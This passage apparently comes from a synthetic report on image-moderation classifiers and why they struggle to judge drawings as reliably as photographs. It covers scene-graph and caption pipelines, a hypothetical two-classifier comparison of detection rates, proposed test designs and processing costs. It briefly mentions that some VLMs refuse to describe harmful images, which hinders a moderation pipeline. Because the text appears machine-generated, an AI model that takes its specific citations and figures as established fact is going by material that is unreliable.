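A classifier could work in two steps, where the first describes the image in a sentence and the second classifies it using only that sentence. If the first step produces "one man is stabbing another" for both a photograph and a drawing, the second step has to classify them the same way, because it receives no information about brushstrokes. Moderators can also read the sentence to find out which step caused an error.

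*SenBen* (Akyon and Temizel, 2026) describes a picture with a scene graph instead of a sentence. The graph lists the people and objects in the picture, their attributes, and the relations between them. For example, it might connect a man marked "aggression" to a woman marked "distress" by the relation "hitting". A platform can then choose which attributes and relations to block without retraining the model. Akyon and Temizel collected 13,999 frames from 157 films, had Gemini 3 Pro draft a graph for each, and corrected the drafts by hand. They then trained a compact model with 241 million parameters on the results.

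The graphs have a vocabulary of 25 kinds of object, 28 attributes and 14 relations, and they omit anything it doesn't cover. Because "holding" is one of the relations, the lifeguard's rescue and a strangling could both be recorded as one person holding another, and no later step could tell them apart. The study tests the model only on film frames, so it is unclear how well the model would describe a drawing.

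Captions can use any word, but they often leave out important details. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) reports that replacing images with captions did not help two of three VLMs judge everyday dangers, and helped the third only slightly, because many of the dangers lay in small details. Earlier benchmarks had found that captions made models safer. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also found that a caption was enough in most cases where the picture stays the same and only the user's request changes. Captions seem to work unless the verdict depends on a detail rather than the general situation.

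Bao and colleagues designed VModA to recover such details. It enlarges parts of the image, then uses a VLM to generate descriptions at several levels, including the objects, the scene and any implied meaning. A language model compares these descriptions with the rules. Bao and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 54.3 percent over existing methods, though that figure comes from the most favorable of many comparisons. They also note that some VLMs refuse to describe harmful images, which is a problem for VModA because it depends on those descriptions.

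The choice of caption can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) moderated 3,689 Bluesky posts with text-only models, replacing images with neutral descriptions from a small VLM. A neutral caption is useless to the judge if it omits the harm, as when "A man has his hands around a woman's neck" becomes "Two people on a beach." Mazzoni and Failla sensibly repeated their analysis with other caption models. A caption should also mention the medium, or the judge can't apply an exception for art.

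### Crossing harm with medium

None of these methods has had the test that would settle the report's main question for it. Such a test needs harmful and harmless scenes, each as both a photograph and a drawing. Suppose two classifiers take it, with these results:

| | Photographs: harmful flagged | Photographs: harmless flagged | Drawings: harmful flagged | Drawings: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
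| Classifier A | 90% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Classifier B | 90% | 5% | 90% | 60% |

Recall alone makes B look perfectly robust, because it catches 90 percent of the harmful scenes in both media. But B also flags most of the harmless drawings. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate accounts for this. The result is 0.85 for both classifiers on photographs, but on drawings it falls to 0.45 for A and 0.30 for B.

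F1 would reverse this ranking. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless drawings, A has an F1 of 0.65 and B has 0.72. Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7 percent of posts on Bluesky were unsafe. If the same share of drawings were harmful, then among 1,000 drawings A would catch about 14 of the 27 harmful ones and wrongly flag 49 harmless ones, while B would catch 24 and wrongly flag 584. A children's site with many human reviewers might still prefer B, but B's verdicts are a weaker indication of whether a drawing is harmful.

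The four rates also help explain the errors. A has become worse at telling harmful drawings from harmless ones. If it had simply given all drawings lower scores, its false alarms should have become rarer along with its hits, but they stayed at 5 percent. B has become worse at this too, because if it had simply given all drawings higher scores, it should have caught more than 90 percent of the harmful ones.

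People have to confirm that each drawing still shows what the photograph shows. They should see the drawing first, as the boy raised without picture books did, so that they don't learn what to look for from the photograph. They should say who is doing what to whom before deciding whether the policy forbids it. If they disagree about either version, researchers should drop the whole scene, including its harmless counterpart. The policy should treat drawings and photographs alike, at least for this test. Researchers should also choose the scenes before running any classifier, which Qu and colleagues did not do in their oil-painting test.

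The test needs a fairly large set of drawings. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless drawings, the margin of error on A's 0.45 is about 0.08. With 20 of each, it is about 0.24, which is too large to distinguish A from B with any confidence.

### Making the test harder to pass for the wrong reasons

A classifier could pass the basic version with a shortcut, such as by recognizing dark streets in both media if most of the harmful scenes are set there and most of the harmless ones are picnics. The test should therefore use counterfactual pairs within each style, such as charcoal drawings of the lifeguard's rescue and of the strangling. If one artist draws both by hand, neither has the editing traces that could reveal which images in *SafetyPairs* are safe.

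This gives four pictures per scene, and under a strict score, a classifier would pass a scene only if it judged all four correctly. Random guessing would pass about one scene in 16. A classifier that is right on 90 percent of pictures would pass about 66 percent of scenes if its errors were independent. One that gives both versions of a scene the same verdict would pass none.

Some styles should appear only in the test. Developers can keep charcoal drawings out of their safety training, but they usually can't remove them from the web data used to train CLIP or a VLM. Models trained with and without artistic renditions differ greatly in how well they recognize them, so researchers should report results for common and rare styles separately. They could also commission a few artists to work in a style invented for the test, as long as people can still recognize the scenes.

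Researchers need to fix thresholds in advance, using a separate set of photographs. Otherwise they can choose the threshold that gives the best results on the drawings, which a platform can't do with pictures it has not yet received. A second result, with a threshold chosen on separate drawings, would show how much of the loss could be recovered by adjusting the threshold. The difference can be large. On SSU-Bench, the three VLMs that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues studied judged fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Yet they would score a randomly chosen safe image as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one 77 to 83 percent of the time.

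### What better judgment costs

Platforms and dataset builders may accept a worse classifier if it is much faster. The table shows the reported time per image and how long a million images would take if processed one at a time. The times were measured on different hardware, so only large differences are informative.

| System | Time per image | A million images |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (0.5B) | 0.075 seconds | 21 hours |
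| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 0.16 seconds | 2 days |
| SenBen's scene-graph model | 0.73 seconds | 8 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 seconds | 12 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0 seconds | 69 days |
| CLUE with an 8B model | 22 seconds | 257 days |

In 2024, GPT-4V cost about $20 per 1,000 images, which Qu and colleagues considered impractical for large collections. They noted that researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet instead, flagging an image if either classifier flags it. That combination had an F1 of 0.665 on the categories it covers, compared with GPT-4V's 0.709 on all 11 categories.

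A classifier can follow a policy quickly. PolicyShiftGuard had the highest Policy Shift Score in its comparison and took about a sixth as long as GPT-5.4, partly because it answers in about five tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Longer reasoning raised the score of an untrained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 4.4 to 17.8 percent, but it also increased the time per image from 0.09 to 20 seconds. PolicyShiftGuard did worse when Song and colleagues trained it to reason before answering.

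Slow methods can also help train fast ones. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE's verdicts as labels to train a smaller model, so that CLUE would only have to run while labeling the training data. The smaller model would inherit CLUE's mistakes, including any that come from its rewritten rules.

Another way to save time is to run a small classifier on everything and send only the doubtful images to a VLM. This works badly if the small classifier misclassifies drawings with high confidence, because the VLM never receives them. The step in CLUE where CLIP discards irrelevant rules has a similar weakness. On generated images, this step removed 67 percent of the rules and kept 96.6 percent of those that an image had broken, but nobody has reported how well it works on charcoal drawings. A platform could instead send every image that doesn't look like a photograph to the VLM. The small classifier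 would then only have to recognize the medium, a task for which surface statistics are well suited.
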